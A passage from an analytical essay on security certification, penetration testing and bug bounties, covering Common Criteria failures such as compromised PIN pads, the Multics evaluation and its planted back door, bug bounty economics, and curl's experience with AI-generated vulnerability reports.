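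Common Criteria retains a weaker form of recertification. Its certificates normally last five years, and Germany and the Netherlands also require evaluators to re-examine the oldest certified part of a layered product, such as the chip inside a smart card, every 18 months. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) found in *Chain of trust* that 1% of the Dutch certificates they checked relied on an evaluation older than 18 months, compared with 23% of the German ones. Unpublished reassessments may explain some of the gap. For payment terminals, Murdoch and colleagues instead recommend repeating the evaluation whenever criminals learn a new technique, since a terminal has often gone out of production by the time its certificate expires.

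### Who chooses and pays the laboratory: the PIN pad

The Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme were the two most popular PIN pads in Britain, the devices on which shoppers typed the number that authorised a card payment. In *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson describe buying one of each on eBay and finding that both were easy to tap.

British banks had issued a cheaper type of card that couldn't encrypt the PIN, so the PIN and the card's details travelled between the pad and the card in readable form. The i3300 PIN pad also had a compartment at the back where a criminal could hide a recording device, using equipment costing a couple of hundred pounds. The criminal only had to cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto the wire that carried the data. The recorded data could then be used to make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash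 abroad.

The protection profile for these devices required them to resist PIN taps. According to Anderson and Fuloria, tampering with a single pad was supposed to cost at least $25,000. ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked* quotes the researchers' list of what the attack required: "a bent paperclip, a needle, a short length of wire", and some creative thinking. Criminals were carrying out similar attacks before the researchers published theirs.

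Ingenico's pad had been advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. When the researchers asked for the report and the laboratory's name, they got neither. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the pad for APACS, the British banks' trade association, but no government body had reviewed the work or issued a certificate. GCHQ, the agency responsible for Common Criteria in Britain, did not know of the device. APACS called such products "evaluated" rather than "certified", a distinction few shoppers could have known. Even Patel's 2026 study calls the pad "certified". APACS refused to withdraw its approval.

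Common Criteria never approved this product, but a laboratory licensed under the scheme still passed a pad that failed one of its profile's central requirements. The vendor normally chooses and pays the laboratory, so it has a reason to prefer one that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. The main safeguard against this conflict of interest is the review that the pad avoided. A government body can in principle revoke a bad laboratory's licence, but as of 2012 Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case in which this had happened. They also report that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business.

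Anderson and Fuloria give an example of why governments hesitate. In the late 1990s France wanted a European standard for digital tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours, that would suit French suppliers. Britain and Germany objected that the design was insecure. The French wrote a protection profile to match the design and had an English laboratory evaluate it. Britain then gave way rather than cast doubt on a laboratory it had licensed.

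The people who rely on a certificate may not be the ones who pay for it. When British banks refused to refund customers, they argued that the card system was secure, so anyone whose PIN had been used must have been careless or dishonest. A party has less reason to protect a system well if someone else bears the losses. Anderson and Fuloria partly blame this arrangement for a 50% rise in British card fraud over three years, although fraud can rise for many reasons.

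Most of this evidence consists of individual cases from one group of Cambridge researchers. The cases support a convincing argument that the incentives are bad, but they don't measure how much those incentives lower standards.

Online shops that accept cards have to meet the card industry's security standard, and many must pass scans by approved companies that the shops themselves hire. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) tested this scanning. They built a shop called BuggyCart with 35 flaws that they could switch on and off, then ran six commercial scanners against it. None of the six fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines, and scanning companies certified the shop while it still had major flaws. The researchers also ran a simple scanner they had written on 1,203 real shops and found that 86% had at least one violation that should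 have disqualified them.

This is stronger evidence than a list of famous failures because the researchers knew which flaws were there to find. But it doesn't show why the scanners missed them. The scanning companies may have wanted to keep their customers happy, or their tools may have been poor.

### What thousands of certificates show

Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure how often certified products have known flaws. They downloaded the public documents for 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, 1,631 of them active and the rest archived, and looked up the products in the US National Vulnerability Database. This public catalogue of software and hardware flaws lists the affected products in a standard format. Their program accepted a match only if the vendor's name was identical, the main version numbers agreed and the product names were similar enough. When two of the researchers checked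 the matches for 100 certificates by hand, 89% were correct.

The program linked 362 certificates, about 7%, to at least one vulnerability. That figure is probably too low, because only 684 certificates matched any product in the database, and a flaw in an unmatched product would not show up. Just over half of those 684 had a vulnerability, but that share is probably too high, because products often enter the database when somebody finds a flaw in them.

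About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the product's certification date. The evaluators may not have missed all of these, because some vendors may have installed a patch before the evaluation. The public documents don't record whether they did. The most common weaknesses, such as memory errors and poor input checking, were similar to those in open-source software.

The researchers also tested whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer or less severe flaws. They left out smart cards, whose makers rarely report flaws to the database. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A negative number means stricter requirements went with fewer or less severe flaws.

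| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |

Higher evaluation levels had almost no correlation with the number of known flaws, but they did correlate with milder ones. Janovsky and colleagues call this second relationship strong, which seems generous, because a correlation of −0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in severity rankings (0.28² ≈ 0.08). It also doesn't show that the extra scrutiny caused the difference. Vendors tend to seek high levels for particular kinds of product, which may have milder flaws anyway, and popular products attract more people who look for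 flaws. The result is compatible with a modest benefit from stricter evaluation, but weak support for paying several times as much for a higher level.

### How flaws spread through certified components

A smart card usually consists of an application running on an operating system, which runs on a chip. Each of these layers may have its own certificate. The vendor of the finished card doesn't have to prove again that the chip is secure, only show that the card uses it correctly. This saves money, but many products can inherit the same mistake.

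In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky and colleagues mapped these dependencies by searching certification documents for references to other certificates. They labelled 400 references by hand and trained a program to classify the rest, with an error rate of roughly 10%. About 62% of smart-card certificates relied on another certified product. The most widely used component was an Infineon chip with the ROCA flaw, and 77 other certified products depended on it directly or indirectly. For clusters of at least ten linked products, the researchers estimated that a critical flaw in the central component could affect 70% of the products in an average cluster. They excluded the largest cluster, of 707 products, because it was too big to check by hand.

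In November 2023, the ten most relied-upon components affected 23% of smart cards with a valid certificate. Matyas and Svenda gave a figure of 16% in March 2026, so the concentration may be decreasing.

Estonia's experience with ROCA shows how hard it can be to trace a shared flaw. In June 2017 an Austrian company sent EU governments a memo that named two affected products and mentioned a weakness in a cryptographic library. Estonia's identity cards used a different chip with the same library, so the government didn't realise that the memo applied to it. It found out in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with those cards. Janovsky and colleagues later tried to trace the connection from the two products in the memo. They found more than a hundred certificates that cited the same chips, but Estonia's was not among them, so they had to search for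 the library's version number instead.

*Chain of trust* describes some vendors who responded to a vulnerability by narrowing the scope of their certificate instead of fixing the flaw. This can be reasonable if the vulnerable part can't be updated, but it restores the certificate without making the product safer. The scope can also be narrow from the start. The evaluation of one certified network camera assumed that no attacker could connect a malicious device to the camera's local network.

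### Did the certificates promise more than this?

Patel argues that a certificate was never a guarantee of a flawless product, and finds most of these failures predictable once a reader knows what a certificate covers. That argument works for the IBM 4758, whose hardware performed as certified, but it doesn't excuse the PIN pad, because the laboratory was supposed to check its resistance to taps. ROCA and EUCLEAK are harder to judge. The evaluators claimed that the chips could resist highly capable attackers, which required more than a check of the paperwork but didn't mean the chips had no flaws.

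Another objection is that famous failures are a biased sample, because researchers publish when they break a certified chip, not when it withstands two years of attack. This is a fair objection to the claim that certified products are usually insecure. It applies less to the PIN pads, because the researchers chose the two most popular models and broke both. Public records can also understate failures. Janovsky and colleagues found only two distinct vulnerabilities recorded for certified smart cards, which they attributed to the industry's reporting habits rather than to the quality of the cards.

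A fair verdict would also have to count the flaws that laboratories found and vendors fixed before certification. The laboratories record these in confidential reports, so outsiders can't count most of them and see mainly the failures. The sec-certs researchers also didn't compare certified products with similar uncertified ones, which would show whether evaluation makes products safer.

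## How penetration testing works and where it falls short

Outside researchers found many of the flaws in certified products by attacking devices already on sale. In a penetration test, the owner of a system hires people to attack it, within agreed limits, before a hostile attacker does. Clark Weissman published the best-known procedure, the flaw hypothesis method, in 1973, and the UC Davis course *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025) still teaches it.

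### From scope to retest

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008, divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the client and the testers agree on the scope, the goals and the rules of engagement. The rules may ban certain tools, restrict the work to particular hours, or require testers to stop before any step that would cause damage. The testers should also check that the network addresses on the client's list belong to the client, so that they don't attack someone else's computers.

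The client then decides what to tell the testers. Testers playing an outsider may get only a range of network addresses and have to learn the rest from public sources. Testers playing an insider start behind the firewall with the access and information of an ordinary employee, or sometimes of an administrator. Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, makes a related distinction between "closed box" tests, in which the team can only send inputs from outside, and "open box" tests, in which it can run its own code on the system. Weissman prefers open box tests for general-purpose operating systems.

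Discovery begins with reconnaissance. Testers scan for machines and the services running on them, note software versions and collect employees' names. They then check the services and software versions against databases of known flaws. Automated scanners do this quickly, but people are better at finding new or obscure flaws.

In Weissman's method, much as in the NIST procedure for voting machines, the team brainstorms possible flaws and ranks them. The ranking takes into account how likely each flaw is to exist. The team gets ideas from flaws in similar systems, parts of the design that nobody can explain clearly, and interfaces between components, which are often no single person's responsibility.

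One of Weissman's examples comes from TENEX, a 1970s operating system. TENEX compared a password with the correct one character by character and stopped at the first mismatch. An attacker could place a guess in memory so that its first character was at the end of one page and the rest was on a page that wasn't loaded. TENEX rejected the guess if the first character was wrong, but if it was right, TENEX went on to the missing page and caused a fault that the attacker could detect. The attacker could then shift the guess by one character and work on the second. For a password of eight lower-case letters, this reduces the maximum number of guesses from 26⁸, about 209 billion, to 26 × 8 = 208.

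Weissman and NIST differ on how to confirm a suspected flaw. NIST's testers exploit it, then use whatever access they gain to look for more targets, alternating between attack and discovery. Weissman wants testers to do most of the checking by reading code and documents, and to run live tests only for complicated cases. He argues that building a working break-in takes time the team could spend finding other flaws.

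In the next step, generalisation, testers check whether a confirmed flaw belongs to a larger class. When Linde tested an IBM operating system in the 1970s, a simple coding error turned out to come from a shared macro, a piece of code that programmers reuse, so the same error appeared in several places. Teams also try combining flaws. In one attack that Weissman describes, Linde and a colleague used three flaws that a tester would probably have ignored individually, because each looked harmless. One let them put their own instruction into the system's storage. Another made the hardware return the wrong memory address after an error, and the third let them trigger that error at the right moment. Together, the flaws made the system copy the attackers' instruction over its own memory map, which gave them complete control.

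The final report lists the flaws, rates their risk and recommends repairs. The best reports also record what didn't work. Draft rules from 2007 for testing US voting machines, in TGDC's *Security and Transparency Subcommittee Teleconference Draft Minutes*, would have required the team to list every hypothesis it considered, explain why it rejected some and describe how it tested the rest. A reader would learn much more from this than from a list of successful attacks. After the repairs, the testers should check that each one works and hasn't created a new flaw. Weissman thought this required repeating the whole test, which few clients would want to pay for.

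### The Multics evaluation

Multics was probably the most secure commercial operating system of the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted to use it at the Pentagon for people with different security clearances, and proposed a project to strengthen it. Honeywell, the manufacturer, declined because it considered Multics secure enough already, so the Air Force set out to show that it wasn't.

*Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) reports the results of work done between March 1972 and June 1973, and *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints the report with a commentary. Karger and Schell, both officers, worked only part-time on the attack on Multics. They aimed to find one weakness in each of three areas: the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. They practised on an Air Force machine in Rome, New York, before attacking the one at MIT, and tried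 to avoid detection as a real spy would.

The testers found the hardware flaw partly by luck. They had written a program that tested the machine's protections once a minute to detect component failures. In 1,100 hours no component failed, but the program revealed a design error. A particular arrangement of instructions made the processor skip its check on whether a user was allowed to read or write a piece of data. Honeywell's engineers had introduced the error in a modification at MIT, then copied the modification to every other site.

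One of the software flaws was in the way the system's privileged core checked requests from ordinary programs:

1. A program asked the core to write a result to a location in memory, and supplied a pointer to that location.
2. The core followed the pointer to check that the program was allowed to write there.
3. The attackers' pointer used a hardware feature that moved it to a new location each time it was followed.
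4. The check therefore saw a permitted location, and the core then wrote to a forbidden one.

Security specialists now call this "time-of-check to time-of-use", and Weissman lists it among the classes of flaw that testers discovered by generalising from single cases.

With flaws like these, the attackers could change the system's record of who they were and act as any user, including the administrator. They could also reset a file's last-modified date. They copied the password file too, but considered it of little value because anyone able to read it could already read everything else.

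The table gives their estimates of the effort. "Total" includes confirming each weakness and, except for the master mode flaw, writing convenient tools to exploit it.

| Weakness or task | Hours to identify | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware skips the access check | 60 | 73 |
| Core checks one location and writes to another | 1 | 30 |
| User can jump into privileged "master mode" code | 0.5 | 2.5 |
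| Privileged code trusts an address the user can change | 0.5 | 88.5 |
| Forging a user's identity | 5 | 15 |
| Planting a back door | 5 | 18 |
| Reading the password file | 1 | 30 |
| **Total** | **73** | **257** |

Computer time cost another $1,560. Making the attacks easy to use took 146 hours, more than half the total, which supports Weissman's complaint about working break-ins. But Honeywell had already dismissed the Air Force's concerns, and a list of theoretical flaws might not have changed its mind.

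Karger and Schell estimated that a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience programming Multics could have done the work. They may have slightly underestimated the skill required, because both had worked on the team that developed Multics. But they broke in without using privileged accounts, and any user at MIT could read the source code.

The work also shows why penetration tests on live systems are risky. Early on, the attackers crashed the MIT machine because they relied on an outdated program listing, and the staff blamed a disk error. Typing mistakes later caused two more crashes.

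### Why repairing each flaw wasn't enough

Karger and Schell concluded that "patches" could not make a system like Multics secure against a determined attacker. They were rejecting the approach that security specialists call "penetrate and patch". The vendor has to find and fix every flaw, because an attacker needs only one, but each round of testing finds only some of them.

MIT's repair of the pointer flaw, for example, blocked the attack but didn't solve the general problem of checking what users pass to the core. Its programmers had changed the check in February 1973, independently of the attackers, so that it refused any pointer with a special modifier. Another flaw came from an unfinished repair. The designers had once let users change a memory register that privileged code assumed was fixed. They began searching for all the code that depended on the old assumption but never finished,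 and the attackers used a piece they had missed.

New flaws also appeared while people were fixing old ones. Honeywell's next machine, the 6180, moved important protections into hardware, which made the earlier software attacks useless. But an Air Force analyst crashed it at the first login, and the conversion to the 6180 had left a second route to a set of privileged commands. The team found and exploited this route in less than five hours. In September 1973 it demonstrated the result by printing an unauthorised message on the operator's console at Honeywell's plant. Honeywell took until March 1974 to identify the cause. A month earlier, Saltzer (1974) had sent colleagues *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*, which covered known flaws still awaiting repair at MIT.

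The attackers wanted to restructure Multics around a security kernel, the small, provable core that Schell also advocated elsewhere. They thought an improved Multics could, in the meantime, safely serve users who all had at least a Secret clearance. An Air Force command stopped the kernel project in 1976, but Honeywell shipped the improved version, which earned the Orange Book's B2 rating in 1985.

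Weissman accepts that penetrate and patch is a losing strategy on its own, but notes that products usually improve in small steps, through new versions that correct old faults. Generalisation also helps, since a team that finds a faulty macro can remove many flaws at once. The Multics record gives some support to both sides. The new hardware eliminated a class of attacks that patches had only narrowed, but it had its own mistakes that somebody had to find by testing. How much patching achieves depends largely on how many flaws the product has. Fixing five flaws makes an attacker's work noticeably harder if there were ten to begin with, but barely harder if there were a thousand.

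In 2002 Karger and Schell argued that security had become worse since their report. Most operating systems then on sale lacked protections that Multics had in the early 1970s. For example, a buffer overflow happens when a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Multics had few of them because its programming language enforced length limits and its hardware prevented data from being run as code. Vendors told Karger and Schell that customers wouldn't pay for high security, while customers said that no mainstream vendor had offered it.

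### A back door that testing is unlikely to find

The attackers had also wanted to know whether they could plant a back door and have the manufacturer deliver it. Their first back door, at MIT, opened the system's core to any program that supplied a secret 72-bit key. A tester without the key, making a million guesses a second, would need about 150 million years to try all 2⁷² possibilities. Someone who read the machine code might notice the extra instructions, but the source code would look normal.

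Honeywell removed that back door before it could spread. The team put a second, deliberately harmless one into the software for the 6180 and confirmed that Honeywell delivered it to the Pentagon. Karger and Schell say that auditors at General Motors came across it about a year after the 1974 report, when it returned an odd error code. According to Multicians, nobody ever discovered a back door in a 6180 Multics, but Karger and Schell's account is more credible because they planted this one.

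They concluded that hiring ethical hackers was "utterly useless" for detecting this kind of sabotage. They still thought penetration testing could find some kinds of flaws for repair, and one of them worked in an IBM group that did it.

### How much depends on the testers

Weissman reports that on systems with the Orange Book's lower ratings, four people working for six months typically list about 1,000 possible flaws, examine the 400 most promising and confirm 50 to 100. They never examine the other 600 or so. If only one in twenty of those were real, the team would have missed about 30 flaws that it had already thought of.

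Most tests are much smaller than Weissman's example. The 2007 draft for voting machines set a minimum of 12 staff weeks, roughly a ninth of that effort. A team could agree to stop after finding a set number of flaws, but Weissman, like Kelsey, says the money usually runs out first. Weissman also found that productivity fell after about six months because the work is exhausting.

The variation Kelsey and Schell noticed between teams can be large. Weissman recalls that one group of researchers expected flaws in IBM's OS/VS2 to be hard to find. Another group, using the flaw hypothesis method, reported more than twenty flaws in less than ten hours and continued to confirm about one per person per hour. This is only one case, and the second group had a reason to advertise its method, but the gap is too large to attribute to luck.

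*Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing*, written by a practitioner, gives a mundane reason for such differences. A creative tester can spend days on an unusual attack because it is fun and then have too little time for the rest of the system, while another may cover the whole system but miss that attack. A client who receives only one tester's report can't tell what the other's would have contained.

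Ideally, several teams would test the same system independently and someone would count how many findings they shared, but there are more anecdotes about this than measurements. Automated tools offer a partial comparison. *Comparative evaluation of approaches & tools for effective security testing of Web applications* found that Yasca, which reads source code, was the best at detecting high-severity flaws, while Iron WASP and Vega, which attack the running application, did better on medium and low-severity ones. Anyone who ran only one of these tools would miss flaws that another could find. The same is probably true of human testers, who differ in training, interests and methods, but the tool results can't show how much their findings would differ.

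The scope of a test also excludes some methods open to a real intruder, who can work at night, use a banned tool, bribe an employee or break in through a supplier that never agreed to take part. NIST advises testers to reproduce both the most likely and the most damaging attacks, including those by a corrupt administrator, but a client worried about disruption may exclude these attacks.

### When the penetration test becomes a checklist item

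Open-ended testing is supposed to catch what a checklist misses, but a regulator can make a penetration test one of the items on the checklist. The payment card industry's security standard requires many businesses to have internal and external penetration tests at least once a year and after any significant change, fix the exploitable flaws, and test again. NIST notes that federal law requires security testing in the US government at least annually, and that compliance duties often determine how frequently organisations test.

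Such rules guarantee that some testing happens, and many firms would otherwise do none. But an assessor can check the date on a report much more easily than the skill of the people who wrote it. The freelancing article gives typical prices for a test from $1,000 to more than $100,000. A firm that mainly wants the certificate has little reason to choose the more expensive test, especially since a better team will probably find more problems for it to fix.

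Weissman explains that a product could earn an Orange Book rating of B2 or higher only if evaluators completed a penetration test without finding a flaw. A weak team would make that condition easier to meet. Government staff did that testing, but a client that hires its own testers can choose a weak team. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) worry in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside audits of AI companies could similarly become a "checkbox exercise".

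Financial regulators responded by specifying a more realistic test. The Bank of England introduced CBEST in 2014 for important banks and other financial firms. One company first studies which criminals or foreign states are likely to attack the firm and how they operate. Testers then imitate those attackers against the firm's live systems. The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Only a small group inside the firm knows about a TIBER-EU test, so the test also shows whether the ordinary security staff notice an intrusion and respond well.

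Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms selected by authorities to undergo this kind of test, called a threat-led penetration test, normally every three years. The test must cover critical functions on live systems. Detailed rules that took effect in July 2025 require the active attack to last at least twelve weeks. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review the attack together.

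These programmes address several weaknesses of an ordinary test. The testers have more time, the scope is based on what a real enemy would want, and the authorities oversee the work instead of just receiving a certificate. If the testers get stuck, the few insiders who know about the test can give them a "leg-up", such as a working account, so that they can still test what lies behind a strong outer defence. But three years is a long time between tests, and the testers still can't do anything that would seriously harm the firm or its customers.

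The Bank of England publishes anonymised summaries of what CBEST tests find. Many of the weaknesses are ordinary, such as poor passwords, excessive access rights, badly configured or unpatched systems, and staff who fall for deceptive messages. A competent checklist could have caught some of these at lower cost. The more expensive test adds evidence of how far an attacker could get by combining them, and of whether anyone at the firm would notice.

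## How bug bounties work and what they find

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. The organisation pays no reward for a search that fails, whereas a client who orders a penetration test pays a chosen team for its time, whatever the team finds. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) identifies a 1995 programme at Netscape, which made an early web browser, as the forerunner. Google, Intel, Facebook and Microsoft now run their own programmes. Many other organisations use a platform such as HackerOne, which hosts programmes and handles the transactions.

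### From published rules to a published flaw

The organisation first publishes rules that state the programme's scope, meaning which products it covers and which kinds of flaw it will pay for. Google's programme for open-source software, for instance, covers the latest versions of the code in its public repositories and the settings that control who can change that code. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) gives the programme's range of rewards as $100 to $31,337. The organisation usually also promises not to sue people who follow the rules, a protection lawyers call "safe harbour". Without it, a searcher who breaks into a company's system could face legal action even after reporting the flaw.

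The next steps vary, but curl is a well-documented example. It is free software that other programs use to transfer data over the internet. Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026), by the project's founder and lead developer, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes what happened to a report while curl still had a bounty:

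1. The searcher submitted it on HackerOne, where only the searcher and curl's seven-person security team could see it. Someone on the team usually replied within an hour.
2. The team triaged the report, which means working out whether the problem was real and whether it affected security. This took from a few hours to several days. The team dismissed most reports quickly and moved ordinary bugs to a public list.
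3. If the flaw was a real vulnerability, the team and the searcher agreed on a severity (low, medium, high or critical) and worked out a repair.
4. The team released the repair and published an advisory with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue.

The Internet Bug Bounty, a crowdfunded programme, paid curl's rewards. Under the rules published by HackerOne (2026), it rewarded only the first person to report a flaw, and only after the project had fixed and disclosed it. The finder received 80% of the money and the project 20%. Google's staff start from a table of maximum rewards and adjust the amount for factors such as how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how good the report is. Google makes reports about its Chrome browser public 14 weeks after it closes the bug as fixed.

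### What a company gets for its money

A client can tell hired testers where to look, but the owner of a bounty controls only the scope and the prices, and the searchers decide the rest. This brings in people no company would have thought to hire. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google paid 632 people from 68 countries in 2023. But most people who try earn nothing. In the Google programme the paper studied, the vast majority of newcomers never found a flaw that led to a repair request.

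*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) covers three years of bounties for two web browsers. The averages in the table are calculated from the paper's totals.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over three years | About $580,000 | About $570,000 |
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average bounty | About $1,160 | About $3,000 |
| Share of the browser's patched vulnerabilities | 28% | 24% |

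Chrome usually paid small bounties but offered a few large ones, while Firefox paid a fixed amount. Chrome's program found more than twice as many flaws for about the same money, but this doesn't show that its payment scheme was better. Firefox had far more critical flaws, which Finifter and colleagues attributed to a difference in how the two browsers were built.

They also compared the bounties with salaries. Network Computing quotes their assumption that a browser security developer cost $150,000 a year, including a $100,000 salary and 50% more for overheads. Each bounty programme cost somewhat more, at about $190,000 a year. To match the bounties, the developer would have had to find about 167 flaws a year in Chrome or 63 in Firefox, which seems implausible for one person.

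The comparison understates the cost of bounties, though, because it counts the rewards but not the time employees spend checking reports. The searchers also bear much of the cost. In both programmes, the typical recipient had received only one reward, and the work rarely paid as well as a full-time job.

Sridhar and Ng (2021) studied a large private dataset and also concluded that bounties were cost-effective for companies of all types. Companies that pay more may differ from others in ways that also affect how many reports they get, so Sridhar and Ng used a statistical technique, instrumental variables, to try to separate the effect of payment from those differences. Ng worked at HackerOne, which earns its money from bounties, so an independent replication would be useful.

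### What happens when the price goes up

Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google, studied a sudden change in the company's bug bounty rewards. In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010, but did not change rewards for flaws in its least sensitive systems. The researchers counted 957 distinct vulnerabilities that outsiders reported in 2023 and 2024.

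The number of flaws found each month rose from about 37 before the change to about 50 after it. Google was paying more for each flaw by then, and the researchers estimated that doubling the average payment would bring in only about 20% more flaws. The number found in the most sensitive systems rose much more, from six in the eighteen months before the change to twenty in the six months after it. Experienced searchers moved towards these systems, and a few very productive newcomers joined. Two Google programmes that had not changed their reward tables showed no significant change in the number of flaws found.

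The evidence is limited because twenty is a small number, six months is a short time, and a separate bounty that Google launched for its cloud services in October 2024 may have attracted attention of its own. Still, the largest increase came where rewards had risen most, so the reward table probably influences where people search. This gives the organisation some control, but mistakes in the table leave gaps in the search. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, 2023) studied Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, and recommended larger incentives to look for the kinds of flaw that attackers are likely to exploit.

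### Why searchers move on

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) analysed the rewards from 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Most discoveries came soon after a programme's launch, and the rate then fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. A year after launch, a typical programme therefore paid for about a fifth as many flaws per week as in its first week (1/52^0.4 ≈ 0.21).

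The researchers then estimated what one person could expect to earn by staying with one programme. The chance of finding a kth flaw fell as k^−1.85, while the total reward for k flaws grew as k^1.40. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff proportional to k^−0.45, so the payoff at the tenth flaw is about a third of that at the first. The same calculation across all 35 programmes gives k^0.19, which rises slowly. A searcher therefore does better by moving to another programme than by continuing to search the same one. Searchers seem to do this, since each new programme launched in a month was associated with roughly one fewer report to each existing programme. The calculation leaves out the cost of the searcher's time, which nobody had recorded.

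Programmes can make up for this by attracting new people. The number of flaws found grew as the number of searchers raised to the power 1.10, so twice as many searchers found about 2.1 times as many flaws. Maillart and colleagues' explanation is that each person has particular skills and ways of thinking, finds the flaws these reveal, and then slows down. That would also explain why new members of Schell's Air Force teams found holes that earlier teams had missed.

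This result is harder to interpret than the falling payoff. Large, well-known products probably attract more searchers and also have more flaws, so doubling the number of people searching one product might not double the number of flaws they find.

### What bounties miss

The falling payoff is a particular problem for difficult work. Someone who spends six months on a hard problem may find nothing, or may find the flaw a day after somebody else reported it. Roche's attack on the YubiKey came from a project of about two years, and few people could afford to work that long for only a chance of a reward. Very large prizes help to some extent. SecurityWeek reports that Google still offers up to $250,000 for a complete chain of attacks on Chrome, and the results from 2024 suggest that such sums attract skilled people.

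Bounties also miss whatever the organisation leaves out of scope. In March 2016 the US Department of Defense announced its first bounty, Hack the Pentagon, more than forty years after its tiger teams began breaking into military computers. Maillart and colleagues thought the decision might set a precedent, because it came from "one of the most paranoid organizations in the world". But the department vetted the participants and let them test only public websites, not the systems that its missions depended on. This was a sensible precaution for a first attempt, but it meant that the results gave no evidence about the security of the excluded systems. The evaluation boundary in Common Criteria has the same drawback.

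Bug bounties pay for individual flaws, so they are poorly suited to design faults. Under the Internet Bug Bounty's rules, Karger and Schell could have claimed a bounty for each hole that Honeywell repaired, but probably not for their advice to rebuild Multics around a security kernel, because that advice would not have matched any single repair or CVE number. A hired team can put such advice on the first page of its report.

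The most serious gap is that nobody knows how much searching has taken place. People report the flaws they find but have no reason to report the time they spent finding nothing. A penetration test at least has a known team and a known number of days. When few or no reports come in to a bounty, it's impossible to tell from the number of reports alone whether the product is secure or the searchers have left for a newer programme, as Maillart and colleagues would predict.

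The organisation can learn a little from the reports it rejects, because they show that people are still looking for flaws. When Stenberg wrote *The pressure*, in the first half of 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, yet nobody had found a flaw that deserved a "high" rating since October 2023. That is better evidence of curl's security than receiving no reports would have been, although most of those people may have looked in the same places.

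### How curl's bounty ended

curl's bounty worked well at first. Between April 2019 and January 2026 it led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost a little over $100,000 in rewards, or about $1,150 each. In the early years, more than 15% of reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, mainly because people were submitting reports that AI systems had written and nobody had checked. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, dissects one that described a crash in a function that didn't exist.

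Writing a false report takes almost no effort, but someone at curl had to prove each one false. At a 5% success rate, the team had to read twenty reports for each real vulnerability, compared with six or seven before. According to LWN, Stenberg first added a form that asked people whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He then banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. He also tried shaming them publicly, which helped, but not enough. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

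Stenberg suspected that the money had attracted the bad reports, but HackerOne's figures only partly support this. The number of reports stayed flat or fell slightly at other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, so money alone can't explain why curl received so many bad ones.

### Accurate reports in large numbers

The false reports did stop, but the volume soon rose again. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written that April, puts the rate of reports at about twice that of 2025 and the share that were real vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%. Almost all the searchers were using AI tools, which had become much better. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same thing. By October, according to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026), curl had received hundreds of reports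 within a few months, all involving AI to some extent.

curl had dropped its rewards shortly before the tools improved, so it is difficult to say which change ended the false reports. Google's experience suggests that money still mattered. In October 2026 it suspended its open-source bounty until 2027 because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google was still paying, and curl, which wasn't, was getting mostly accurate reports. But the two may define "valid" differently. Google could be rejecting real bugs that have no effect on security, which curl counts separately.

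AI companies have also started to search for flaws themselves. Anthropic runs a service called OSS Scanner, which examines important open-source projects whose maintainers have signed up. On 5 November 2026 it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email, most with a way to reproduce the problem. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
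|---|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases, but it was much less accurate at assessing whether the problem mattered. The one completely wrong report recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The 11% figure somewhat understates the scanner's performance, because curl had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to use the word "vulnerability", and noted that no user had ever run into most of these problems.

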